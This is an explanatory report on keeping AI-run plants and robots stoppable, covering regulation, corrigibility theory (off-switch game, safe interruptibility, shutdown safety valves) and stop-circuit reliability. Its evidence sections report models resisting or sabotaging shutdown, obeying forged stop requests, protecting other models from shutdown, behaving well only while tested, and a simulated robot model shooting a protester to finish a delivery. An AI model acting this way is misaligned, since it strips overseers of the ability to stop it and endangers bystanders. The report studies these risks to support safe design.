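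Sharma and Pursiainen allow a system to use several modes at once, and the reactor would need all four. People are in command when they set the range of 75 to 85 °C, on the loop while the AI moves the target within that range, and in the loop when they approve a restart. The trip, which contains no AI, is fully automated because waiting for permission would delay it by minutes.

### Official guidance and state laws

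CISA and its partners recommend that every process that uses AI be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control. They advise operators to decide in advance what drop in the AI's performance triggers the switch, and to include in their emergency plans how the AI can fail and how to bypass it. The agencies also want a person involved wherever an AI actively controls equipment, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

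An operator can negotiate control over a device's AI far more easily before buying the device than after an incident. Suppliers now build AI into industrial devices, some of which need an internet connection to work, so disconnecting the AI could also disable the device. CISA advises buyers to ask whether the product can run on site without the supplier's cloud, and to have the contract state when AI features can be turned off and give the operator that control.

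All of this guidance is voluntary, though Montana came close to making part of it law. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable that control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". They would also have had to consider the disruption a full shutdown could cause before starting one, test a plan for running the facility without the AI, and review that plan every year.

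MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that legislators removed these duties before the bill passed. The Montana law requires only that the operator write a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the AI, taking account of a recognised framework. A plan prepared under federal rules is enough to comply. The Act applies to AI that makes or substantially shapes a "consequential decision", which it does not define, and exempts AI meant for a "narrow procedural task". An operator could argue that setting a temperature is such a task. The softer wording may spread to other states, because ALEC's model bill, the *Right to Compute Act*, also refers to a risk management policy.

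California's SB 1011 shows how hard it is to write a stronger rule. Senator Jerry McNerney's bill would have required electricity and gas utilities to let qualified staff override automated decisions and to get human approval for every high-risk one. *Utility Infrastructure AI Safety, Oversight, and Workforce Protection Act* (2026), an analysis by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, found that the bill's definitions also covered equipment that contains no AI. These included automatic reclosers, which cut power to a line when they detect a fault and restore it if the fault clears, and valves that shut off gas in an earthquake. Waiting for human approval before either device acts could start or worsen a fire.

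The committee proposed limiting the bill to AI models. That is the right correction, since a rule meant to keep AI under control should not slow the simple automatic devices that protect people when AI fails. The bill stalled on 28 May, when it went to the inactive file at McNerney's request, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026). Another of McNerney's bills would require state agencies that use AI in critical infrastructure to have a person monitor the system and, with some exceptions, approve its actions, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833*. It passed the state Senate 37–0 in 2025 but was still waiting in the Assembly in April 2026.

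The European Union's AI Act, as Sharma and Pursiainen summarise it, classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. People must be able to oversee such a system, and they must have the competence, training and authority to do so. Where relevant, the system also needs built-in limits that it cannot override. An AI that only optimises a process might not count as a safety component, in which case these requirements could fail to apply.

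### When nobody can run the plant by hand

A plant can have a well-built switch for removing its AI and still be unable to use it. If the AI runs the process well for five years, operators get little practice running it themselves. Experienced staff retire, and managers see little reason to replace them. When the AI fails, it will probably be in unusual conditions that it was not trained for, and the remaining operators will have to take over a difficult process with little experience of controlling it even in easy conditions.

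CISA lists this loss of manual skill among the risks of AI in operational technology. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer opportunities to intervene or reverse course. Neither source measures how quickly this happens. Sharma and Pursiainen add that stress and too much information impair judgement in a crisis, so even operators who remember the procedure may carry it out badly.

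The most useful remedy is to keep the ordinary controllers in working order, so that removing the AI does not mean running everything by hand. In the reactor example, the controller holds 80 °C by itself and the operators only have to watch it. However, a controller tuned for last year's equipment may perform poorly after the plant changes. Engineers therefore have to keep retuning a system that seems to do nothing, and run the plant on it from time to time to check that it still works.

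People also need practice. Suppose a plant has five crews working eight-hour shifts, earns £200,000 a day, and earns 2 per cent less when people run it without the AI. If each crew does one such shift a month, the plant spends 40 hours a month without the AI, which costs

(40 / 24) × £200,000 × 0.02 ≈ £6,700 a month,

or about £80,000 a year. Practising on a live plant carries some risk, so crews should begin when conditions are calm. They can rehearse rare emergencies on a simulator, which is safer but helps only if somebody updates it whenever the plant changes.

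Keeping one extra person on duty at all times takes five employees, because a week has 168 hours and each employee covers about 34 of them after holidays and training. At £60,000 each, they cost £300,000 a year, nearly four times as much as the drills. A manager under pressure will be tempted to pay for the drills and cut the post. But if running the site by hand takes three people, two can't do it, however much they practise.

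A later version of McNerney's bill, the California Legislature's *SB 1011*, would have required utilities to show that they employed enough people to keep human review from being "rendered nominal by understaffing". Other regulators could adopt that clause without the rest of the bill, and could check compliance by asking a utility to disconnect its AI during an ordinary night shift.

Training should also cover how to tell when the AI is wrong. CISA suggests teaching staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature or vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. An independent thermometer is cheaper and easier to trust than an AI that explains its decisions. CISA also recommends such AI, but concedes that nobody yet knows whether the explanations are good enough for industrial use.

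Some tasks are too fast for even skilled operators to take over. An AI that balances a power grid within milliseconds, for example, needs an automatic backup that is already running and can take over at once. The backup will probably be less efficient, so the utility may have to keep more generating capacity in reserve. A utility that is unwilling to pay for that reserve should not give the task to an AI.

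## Whether an AI will let itself be switched off

An AI that sets a reactor's temperature through a narrow gateway can do little to stop anyone from disconnecting it. A mobile robot with hands could physically interfere, so it matters whether its AI would try to prevent a shutdown.

Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the original definition, which Nate Soares and colleagues published in 2015. A corrigible AI tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) points out that the definition also covers any subsystems the AI creates. For example, if a robot's AI has sent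 out two drones, shutting down the robot should bring the drones down too.

### Why a goal can make shutdown an obstacle

The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up the basic argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine whose goal is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to keep the switch from working. The machine needs no fear of death or survival instinct, and the same reasoning applies to almost any unfinished task.

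Thorstad objects that an AI may have several goals at once, including respect for people's wishes, which would give it a reason not to block the switch. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it on command. The coffee argument therefore needs another premise about which goals an AI has and how much weight it gives each one.

Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI would resist shutdown even when carrying on would cause an existential catastrophe. This claim is much stronger than the one a robot's designer has to worry about, because a delivery robot that keeps going for ten seconds while someone's arm is trapped is already dangerous.

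### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the problem as a game between a robot and a person. The robot moves first. It can take an action without consulting the person, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and waiting for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

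Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a pile of old papers. With probability 0.6 they are rubbish and clearing them is worth +10 to the owner. With probability 0.4 the owner needs them and the action is worth −10. The robot's options are worth, on average:

- Acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switching off: 0
- Deferring to an owner who never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is worth 4 more than acting because the owner stops the robot in exactly those cases where it would do harm.

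Real owners make mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer at a rate e, whether the papers are rubbish or not, deferring yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e.

Deferring is better than acting only while e is below 0.4. If the owner decided by tossing a coin, the value of deferring would fall to 1, and the robot would do better to ignore the switch.

The threshold of 0.4 is also the robot's own chance of being wrong. If the robot is right with probability p, acting yields 20p − 10 and deferring yields 10p − 10e, so deferring is better only when e is less than 1 − p, that is, when the owner errs less often than the robot. The table shows what happens as the robot becomes more confident while the owner errs 5 per cent of the time.

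| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 | Defer |
| 90% | 8 | 8.5 | Defer |
| 95% | 9 | 9 | Equal |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | Act |
| 100% | 10 | 9.5 | Act |

A robot that is certain of its judgment has no reason to defer to its owner. If the owner never errs, acting and deferring are both worth 10, and if the owner might err, deferring is worth less. This holds even if the robot's certainty is unjustified, and a robot that is certain but mistaken is the one people most need to stop. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes that, with imperfectly rational people, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. It warns against building AI on models that don't account for uncertainty.

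Designers cannot make a robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. Waiting for an answer also causes a loss. In the example, if the loss from waiting is greater than 4, the robot should not consult even an owner who never makes mistakes.

The off-switch game is a better guide to when an AI should ask permission than to how an emergency stop should work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off-switch. But an emergency stop has to work for anyone, because a robot that weighed each press by the competence of the person pressing might ignore a confused bystander whose hand it was crushing.

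The result also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants, and that the robot's aim is the person's good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources of information might do better to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. A robot with a different aim learns nothing useful from a person's objection, so uncertainty gives it no reason to wait.

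### Learning from interruptions

Robots that learn by trial and error can learn to avoid shutdown even if nobody gave them a reason to. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, someone has to shut the robot down outside and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work is therefore worth 0.5 on average, ignoring the time spent going out, and the robot learns to stay inside. A robot might learn to disable its stop button in the same way.

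"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes treating an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's behaviour and keeping it out of what the robot learns about its task. An agent is safely interruptible if, however often people interrupt it, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Some learning methods do not teach an AI to avoid being stopped. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best available action will follow, so a forced stop does not lower the estimate. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually followed, even if it was forced, so it learns to avoid places where people stop it. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa learn from the action it would have chosen without the interruption. They leave open whether the fix extends to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly.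 Developers commonly use such methods to train language models and walking robots.

The proof requires that the chance that pressing the stop button works start below 1 and rise towards it, because an agent that people always interrupted in some situation might never learn what to do there. An emergency stop that sometimes does nothing is unacceptable on a real robot, though the early training could take place in simulation.

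Safe interruptibility also covers only what a robot learns from being interrupted. A language model's training data includes text about off-switches, so even before its first interruption it could follow Russell's argument that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off.

Some robots should act with the possibility of being stopped in mind. According to *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), a humanoid has to stay within a set of positions and movements from which a fallback controller can bring it to rest without a fall, because someone may press the stop button at any moment. It has to prepare for stops without trying to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong raise a similar problem with scheduled interruptions, which they think may need a completely different solution.

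### Making shutdown the goal

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) explores the opposite approach, making shutdown the AI's primary goal and useful work its secondary one. The AI runs inside a fairly weak software enclosure, or sandbox, which sits inside a much stronger one, with the shutdown button between the two. An AI that cannot break out of the inner sandbox cannot reach the button, so it does the useful work instead, but one capable enough to worry its developers breaks out, presses the button and stops, much as a safety valve opens at a set pressure.

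Developers would have to match the shutdown triggers to the abilities they fear. For instance, if they worry about an AI gaining unrestricted access to the web, they could set up a website that shuts the AI down as soon as it visits. The AI could then be shut down even if nobody noticed the danger or was willing to give up a profitable system.

Conitzer has several worries about the idea. After an AI shuts itself down, its developers may strengthen the inner sandbox and restart it, and competition could push them to do this repeatedly. Developers may fail to foresee a dangerous ability and provide no exit for it. The AI could develop goals that nobody gave it, or delay its shutdown to make changes in the world first. People might come to depend on an AI that works for years before it reaches the button. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves. Even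 an informal proof that the method works must assume that AI abilities do not jump and that people stop building stronger systems after a shutdown.

A body adds another difficulty, because a robot with the goal of shutting down might deliberately fall down a staircase or frighten a bystander into pressing its button. The philosopher Elliott Thornley's version of the problem, which Thorstad quotes, rules out such behaviour by requiring that an AI try neither to prevent nor to cause the pressing of the button. Conitzer's proposal therefore suits an AI model in a data centre better than a robot that the model controls.

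A milder alternative is to train an AI to have no preference about how long it runs. Thorstad describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in which simulated agents collected coins on a grid. The agents learned to choose at random between shorter and longer runs, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they picked. Thorstad objects that such an agent often passes up a longer run that would be far more productive. This is probably less of a problem for a robot, because its operators can decide how long it works.

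### Evidence from robots and software

In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. With only ten physical trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made the behaviour less common in simulation but did not eliminate it.

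Software tests provide far more data. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models that faced shutdown before they had finished a simple task. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials when not instructed to allow shutdown. Adding that instruction to the user's message cut resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is probably where a robot manufacturer would put its stop rule.

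Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines a similar software test and attributes resistance to shutdown to unclear instructions. When the instructions clearly stated that shutdown took priority over the task, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 trials, even when told that a newer model would replace it. Two OpenAI models also complied when given the same wording. All three complied when the shutdown request came after they had finished the task. The researchers see little evidence of a survival drive in this test, though they do not claim that their wording would work everywhere.

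Their result does not show why the models complied. The models may have no tendency to stay on once the instructions are clear. Alternatively, a commenter on the analysis suggests that they do recognize shutdown as an obstacle but currently give more weight to explicit instructions, in which case training on longer tasks could reverse that priority. The test also does not show what a model would do in pursuit of goals it had acquired in training. A robot that stays on because it is confused about its instructions is as dangerous to someone standing next to it as one that defies them, and nobody can write clear instructions for every situation a robot will meet.

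Newer models stop more reliably when asked, but not always. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models 63,000 times by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of software work. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. Overall, they failed to stop in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of tests, depending on the kind of work. The failure rates of GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 per cent. Some models confirmed the signature and still carried on, citing unfinished work.

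Without the signature check, most models stopped less reliably, and some obeyed forged requests. The table gives results for five of the models on command-line tasks.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Obeyed a forged request, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
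| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

If 3,000 robots ran on a model that ignored 0.3 per cent of requests to stop, about nine would keep going after a fleet-wide request, and at 11.7 per cent about 350 would. Many robots might also fail at once, because identical models in the same situation may respond alike.

Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that they test only how a model responds to a shutdown request, and only with goals given in its instructions. An AI that persuaded its operator never to request a shutdown would therefore get a perfect score.

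A model can also fail to stop a robot without resisting shutdown. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tested language models that direct a humanoid robot under safety rules. In one run, the camera turned off while a person was nearby, and Gemini 2.5 Flash issued the stop command hundreds of times without finishing its turn, which left the robot unresponsive. GPT-4o-mini often kept ordering movements after the battery had fallen below the shutdown limit. The paper calls for a watchdog that does not depend on the model.

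### How a body changes the difficulty of unplugging an AI

An AI can be hard to switch off even if it never resists. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists properties that make any system hard to unplug. Giving an AI a body eases some of these problems and worsens others.

Speed is a problem when a system gains power or does damage before people can react. Having a body mostly reduces this problem, because robots have to travel and recharge, and factories have to build more of them, whereas software can spread in seconds. But a robot arm can still injure a person next to it faster than anyone can reach a button.

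People may also fail to notice the danger, because a robot's purpose is no easier to see than a program's, even though the robot itself is easier to find. A robot carrying boxes to the wrong place for a bad reason looks like one doing its job.

A body helps most by limiting copying. Someone can duplicate a model's software cheaply, but each new robot needs motors, a battery and a frame. This advantage shrinks as compatible robots become common, since a copied model could then run on existing machines. Switching off one robot does not stop copies of its model elsewhere.

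Engineers build large software systems so that no single failure stops them. A single robot is comparatively easy to disable because it usually has one battery and one set of motors, although a fleet has thousands of each. A humanoid's body can make it harder to stop, because somebody has to keep it from falling as well as switch it off.

People who depend on a system have a reason to leave it running. This is generally a bigger problem with robots, which may be lifting patients or keeping supply chains moving. The essay predicts that emotional attachment will matter as much as economic need, and warns against letting people come to see AI systems as friends or pets.

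A robot can use people's attachment to it to avoid being switched off. A chatbot can already plead or argue, but a machine that appears to be alive may be more persuasive. IEEE Spectrum's *Good News* discusses research in which people had trouble "killing" robots that seemed alive, yet did so when an authority figure told them to. Operators should therefore decide in advance who will give the order to switch a robot off, and let staff practise on one that asks them not to.

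An AI with a body could also physically stop people from switching it off. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested language models in control of a simulated armed robot that had to deliver a package. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the warehouse entrance in 21 of 30 runs, then carried on with the delivery. Three newer models, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2, never shot anyone. Nobody in the scene was trying to switch the robot off, but a person reaching for its stop button would also be in the way of its task.

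### What hardware must provide

No current test can verify that an AI will accept shutdown in every situation. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that an AI far more capable than people would accept limits it could otherwise overcome only if it genuinely valued accepting them, perhaps through its own reasoning, or if its design made getting round them impossible. The paper identifies no demonstrated design that would hold at that level of ability. Today's robots are an easier case, because a model cannot use persuasion to stop a relay from cutting the power.

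If people cannot verify that an AI will let itself be switched off, they need a stop path that is physically independent of the AI, so that its opinion of the request, or of the person making it, has no effect on the outcome.

The machine also has to reach its safe state without the AI's help. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a humanoid that stands still and keeps its balance when it receives a stop signal or loses communication. Because the motors stay powered, the AI must not be able to alter the balance controller. A support frame that catches the robot would let people cut the power as well.

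Operators need to know when to press the button. An AI that controls everything they see could prevent a shutdown by never showing them a reason for one. At least one camera and one speed sensor should therefore send their data to the operators without passing it through the AI.

A second AI should not be able to veto a stop. Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal I Can't Say That* (2026) discusses research by Yujin Potter and colleagues on models that protect other models from shutdown, and warns that this behavior could undermine the use of AI to monitor AI. A monitoring model can still be useful if it can only trigger extra stops.

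Even a perfect stop circuit halts only the robot's body. The model may still be running in a data centre, with access to other robots, door locks or lifts. Pressing the stop button should therefore also cancel the model's credentials for every other machine, through a server that the model cannot change.

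## Testing stop functions and keeping them working

A stop circuit that the AI cannot override can still fail if one of its parts wears out. Faults in most equipment show up in normal use, but a stop circuit does nothing until someone needs it, so a fault in it can go unnoticed for years.

Fail-safe wiring and automatic checks expose some of these faults, such as a broken wire or a welded relay contact. But they can miss others, such as a joint brake too worn to hold a load, a button jammed by dirt, or a contact that a technician bridged during a repair and forgot to restore. Engineers call these dangerous undetected failures. The main way to find them before an emergency is a proof test, a periodic test meant to reveal hidden faults.

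### The chance that a stop will not work

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a safety function does not work at the moment someone needs it. Suppose that a stop with one channel suffers λ dangerous undetected failures per hour, and that staff test it every T hours and repair whatever they find. Just after a test, the stop almost certainly works. After t hours, the chance that it has failed is

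1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt,

provided λt is small. This chance rises in a straight line from zero to λT just before the next test, so its average is half the final value:

PFD = λT / 2.

Take a rate of one failure per million hours, or one in 114 years. With yearly tests, T is 8,760 hours and

PFD = 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0044,

or about one in 230. With monthly tests, T is 730 hours and the PFD falls to about 0.00037, or one in 2,700. One failure in 114 years may sound negligible, but in a fleet of 3,000 robots with yearly tests, about 13 would have a dead stop button at any given moment.

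IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions needed no more than once a year, each level corresponds to a range of values for the probability of failure on demand (PFD). The examples all use the failure rate above.

| Level | Average PFD | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | One channel, tested every five years: 0.022 |
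| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | One channel, tested yearly: 0.0044 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | One channel, tested monthly: 0.00037 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | Two channels, tested monthly: 0.000018 |

To qualify for a level, a stop function must meet the standard's requirements for the design process as well as fall in the right range. The standard also limits the level a single channel can reach, so a lone relay would not usually reach SIL 3 however often someone tested it. If people use a stop more than once a year, as they might in a busy warehouse, the standard grades it by dangerous failures per hour instead, much as ISO 13849-1 does for its performance levels.

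### Why a second channel helps less than it seems to

When either of two channels can stop the robot, the stop fails only if both have failed. If their faults were independent, the chance that both had failed t hours after a test would be (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the interval T between tests. With yearly tests, that average would be only 0.000026.

Some causes disable both channels at once, however. Water can get into a housing they share, or a technician can make the same mistake on both. If 5 per cent of failures are of this kind,

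PFD ≈ (0.95λT)² / 3 + 0.05λT / 2 = 0.000023 + 0.000219 ≈ 0.00024.

This total is within the range for SIL 3, but common causes now account for nine-tenths of it. A third identical channel would lower it only to 0.00022, because the same water would ruin that channel too. Halving the share of failures that have a common cause would lower it to 0.00013. Money for a third relay is therefore better spent on making the first two different from each other.

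Testing one channel in January and the other in July costs no more than testing both together. A shared fault then lasts at most six months instead of a year, provided staff check both channels whenever either has failed. The 5 per cent figure is usually a judgement, because shared failures are too rare for most operators to measure.

### Tests that miss some faults

The formula also assumes that a test finds every fault. Pressing the button on a robot that is standing still shows that the motors lose power, but not that the brakes can hold a load. Suppose a quick monthly test of a single channel finds 90 per cent of faults, and the rest stay hidden until someone replaces the equipment after ten years (87,600 hours):

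PFD = 0.9 × λ × 730 / 2 + 0.1 × λ × 87,600 / 2 ≈ 0.0047.

That is slightly worse than a thorough test once a year. Combining a quick monthly test with a thorough yearly one lowers the figure to about 0.0008.

Passing tests cannot prove that a stop is as reliable as the calculation suggests. After n presses without a failure, an inspector can be 95 per cent sure only that the chance of failure per press is below about 3/n. Confirming a PFD of 0.00024 this way would take about 12,500 presses without a failure. The failure rate therefore has to come from component data, and tests are for finding faults.

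### Why the formula does not cover an adversary

The formula models stop failures as random and unrelated to when the stop is needed. A hijacker, or an AI trying to keep its robot running, would have a reason to leave the stop working during tests and disable it when someone needed it. Passing many tests would then be little evidence that the stop would work when needed. An adversary could also deliberately target both channels, so an estimate of 5 per cent for common-cause failures would no longer apply.

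Feng and colleagues describe the traditional division between safety, which deals with random faults, and security, which deals with deliberate attacks. They add that faults and attacks often have the same physical consequences in embodied AI. For example, a malicious laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same error in a robot's distance sensor. Engineers can use past records to estimate how often such reflections occur, but not how often such attacks do. Most of the studies Sárosi reviewed concern physical safety, and fewer deal with cybersecurity.

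More frequent tests are therefore a weak defence against an adversary, and restricting access to the stop circuit is better. Inspectors can still check, preferably unannounced, that the seals are intact and that the safety controller's program matches the approved version.

An AI that recognises a test could behave well until the test ends. This undermines tests of the AI's willingness to stop, but not tests of an independent stop circuit, because a relay opens the same way whether or not the AI knows it is being tested.

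### A test programme

During the first tests, technicians should keep people out of the robot's reach and, if the robot is a humanoid, hang it from a gantry. They can disconnect wires at the terminals instead of cutting them.

| Test | Method | The robot passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Every button | Press each one, including wireless ones, while the robot moves its heaviest permitted load | It reaches its planned safe state, keeps hold of the load and stays stopped until someone resets it |
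| Stopping time and distance | Time ten stops from the press until all motion ends | The longest is within the limit used to position fences and sensors |
| Each wire in the stop circuit | Disconnect one at a time | Every disconnection stops it, and it cannot restart before the repair |
| Network | Disconnect it during a movement, then press the button | It starts its planned response within the time limit, and the button still works |
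| The AI's computer | Freeze it during a movement; in a second run, press the button before the watchdog acts | The watchdog stops the motors on time, and the button works without the computer |

A robot should come out of service if its stop button fails once in testing, even if the button works nine times out of ten, because nobody knows in advance which press will be needed in an emergency.

Feng and colleagues propose similar measurements for embodied AI: how quickly hardware interlocks respond, and how often and how fast a fallback routine succeeds after engineers introduce a fault.

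How quickly a robot stops, and how far it moves before stopping, depend on its speed, load and arm extension. Epson's *Appendix B*, part of a robot manual, gives emergency-stop times and distances at 33, 66 and 100 per cent of each. Testing every combination would mean 27 sets of measurements, or 270 stops if each set has ten. That is reasonable before a robot enters service, but full-speed stops wear the brakes and gears, so routine tests can be limited to the worst combination.

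### What a change in the results means

A robot can pass every test while taking longer and longer to stop. The separation distance includes an allowance for normal variation in stopping times, as described in ISHN's *Measuring devices keep equipment in a safe performance mode*. This allowance gives staff time to act before a worn brake becomes dangerous.

Suppose engineers positioned the light curtain around a fenced arm for a stopping time of 0.60 seconds, and the new arm stops in 0.50. The next three quarterly tests give 0.51, 0.53 and 0.56 seconds. All three are passes, but each increase is 0.01 seconds larger than the last, and on that pattern the next result will be 0.60. A warning level at 0.55 would prompt staff to replace the brake now.

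It helps to record separately how long the robot takes to begin slowing and how long it then takes to come to rest. If the first time rises, the likely cause is a relay or the safety controller. If the second rises, the brakes may be worn, or someone may have fitted a heavier gripper. Results that start to vary more around the same average can mean a loose connection, and deserve investigation even if the robot passes every test.

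If a stop suddenly gets faster, the robot may be braking hard enough to throw its load, or the tester may have run the robot too slowly. In a category 1 stop, the motors do the braking, so the mechanical brakes can wear out without affecting the stopping time. They need a separate test, in which the motor pushes gently against the clamped brake and a sensor checks that the joint does not move.

Software updates can change the robot's speed, its braking curve or what it does when it loses the network. In principle, updating the AI does not affect an independent stop circuit, but the tests check this. A sensible compromise is to run the whole test programme on one robot of each hardware version before releasing an update, then do one timed stop on every other robot before it returns to work. At five minutes per robot, the timed stops would take 250 hours for 3,000 robots. A company that updates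 its robots every week would need six or seven full-time staff to do them, and will be tempted to skip them. It could release fewer updates, or it could put the speed and braking limits in a controller that routine updates cannot change, and then time the stops on only a sample of robots.

### Noticing, deciding and reaching the button

None of these tests includes the person who has to press the button. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) divides that person's response into perceiving the movement, deciding whether it is dangerous and moving the hand. Perception typically takes only 50 to 200 milliseconds, according to the paper's abstract. The person may then make the wrong decision, either ignoring a real threat or stopping a robot that is moving safely.

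Designers should plan for slow responses as well as average ones. Suppose a slow operator takes 1.4 seconds to press the button. At 25 cm/s, long the recommended limit for a robot with a technician beside it, an arm travels 35 cm before braking begins. Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance*, assumed that people keep their faces 20 to 30 cm away to see clearly, and recommended 17 cm/s for robots without a dead-man switch. At that speed, the arm travels about 24 cm in 1.4 seconds.

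People may take much longer when they are not expecting a fault, but not necessarily because they fail to notice it. In a study of five people, *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2022), facial reactions began on average 0.02 seconds before what the researchers judged to be the start of the error. The standard deviation was 2.21 seconds, so some reactions came much later. Software that detected errors from these reactions took about six seconds, which is too slow for an emergency stop.

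People differ even more in when they decide to act. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) had a small humanoid walk towards 41 seated people at 0.4 m/s and asked them to press a button when it reached the limit of what felt comfortable. A fifth of people would already have stopped the robot at a distance of 0.88 to 1.47 m, depending on how it held its arms. People stopped it 31 to 36 cm farther away when its arms were fully extended than when they were lowered. The size of the room affected people's comfort but had no detectable effect on where they stopped the robot. The experiment measured comfort, not reactions to danger, but it suggests that people in a cramped room may not press any earlier, even though they have less space to get away.

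### A hand already over the button

*Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) gives a rare detailed account of an emergency stop outside a reaction-time experiment. Professional dancers improvised with two robot arms, and each arm had its own operator whose job was to watch it and press the stop button if necessary.

In one session, someone replayed a recording on the wrong robot arm. A dancer was leaning back on cushions, expecting only to watch a test, and the operator had her hand over the button. The arm moved strangely. The operator watched it, the dancer drew in both arms, and the person at the control computer made a worried noise and stood up, but nobody spoke. Their unease grew for about ten seconds before the arm turned towards the dancer's legs. The operator pressed the button about two seconds later, when the arm was close to the dancer's thigh.

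Two seconds is a long time for an operator who was watching closely and did not have to reach for the button. She had to decide whether the movement was wrong, and she said afterwards that she had worried about interrupting a dancer who was having a great time. She was also unsure whether she had pressed the button properly. The other arm kept moving because her button stopped only one arm.

In another improvisation, a gripper struck a dancer's back. The operator looked distressed and kept a hand over the button but did not press it because they believed the dancer was taking the risk on purpose. That judgement may have been right for an experienced performer, but it is a poor model for a shop or warehouse, where the person in the robot's path has usually not agreed to any risk.

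Staff elsewhere should therefore have a simpler rule: anyone who is unsure presses the button, and nobody has to justify an unnecessary stop. Benford and colleagues' account also suggests that operators should practise on the real button so they know how it feels when it latches. A shared word such as "stop" would let whoever notices a problem first alert the person with the button. NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, recommends that a second worker who can turn off the robot be present whenever someone works within its reach.

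Managers can also test the operator's response by staging a harmless fault at a slow speed and timing how long the operator takes to press the stop button. They should also count the people who never press it. *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* recorded both how often its nine subjects failed to respond and how far the arm travelled before they responded. If an operator presses too late in one emergency in 20, the human failure rate of 0.05 is about 200 times the 0.00024 calculated for the two-channel circuit. In that case, a light curtain or a lower speed would reduce the risk, while better relays would make almost no difference.

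### The dancing robot in Cupertino

A video that spread in March 2026 shows a humanoid robot knocking plates and chopsticks off a table as it dances at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California. An employee said that someone had accidentally started a more vigorous dance mode (Ngo, 2026, *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware*). One worker grabbed the robot from behind while trying to open its control app on a phone. Two more joined in, and all three had to duck its swinging hands.

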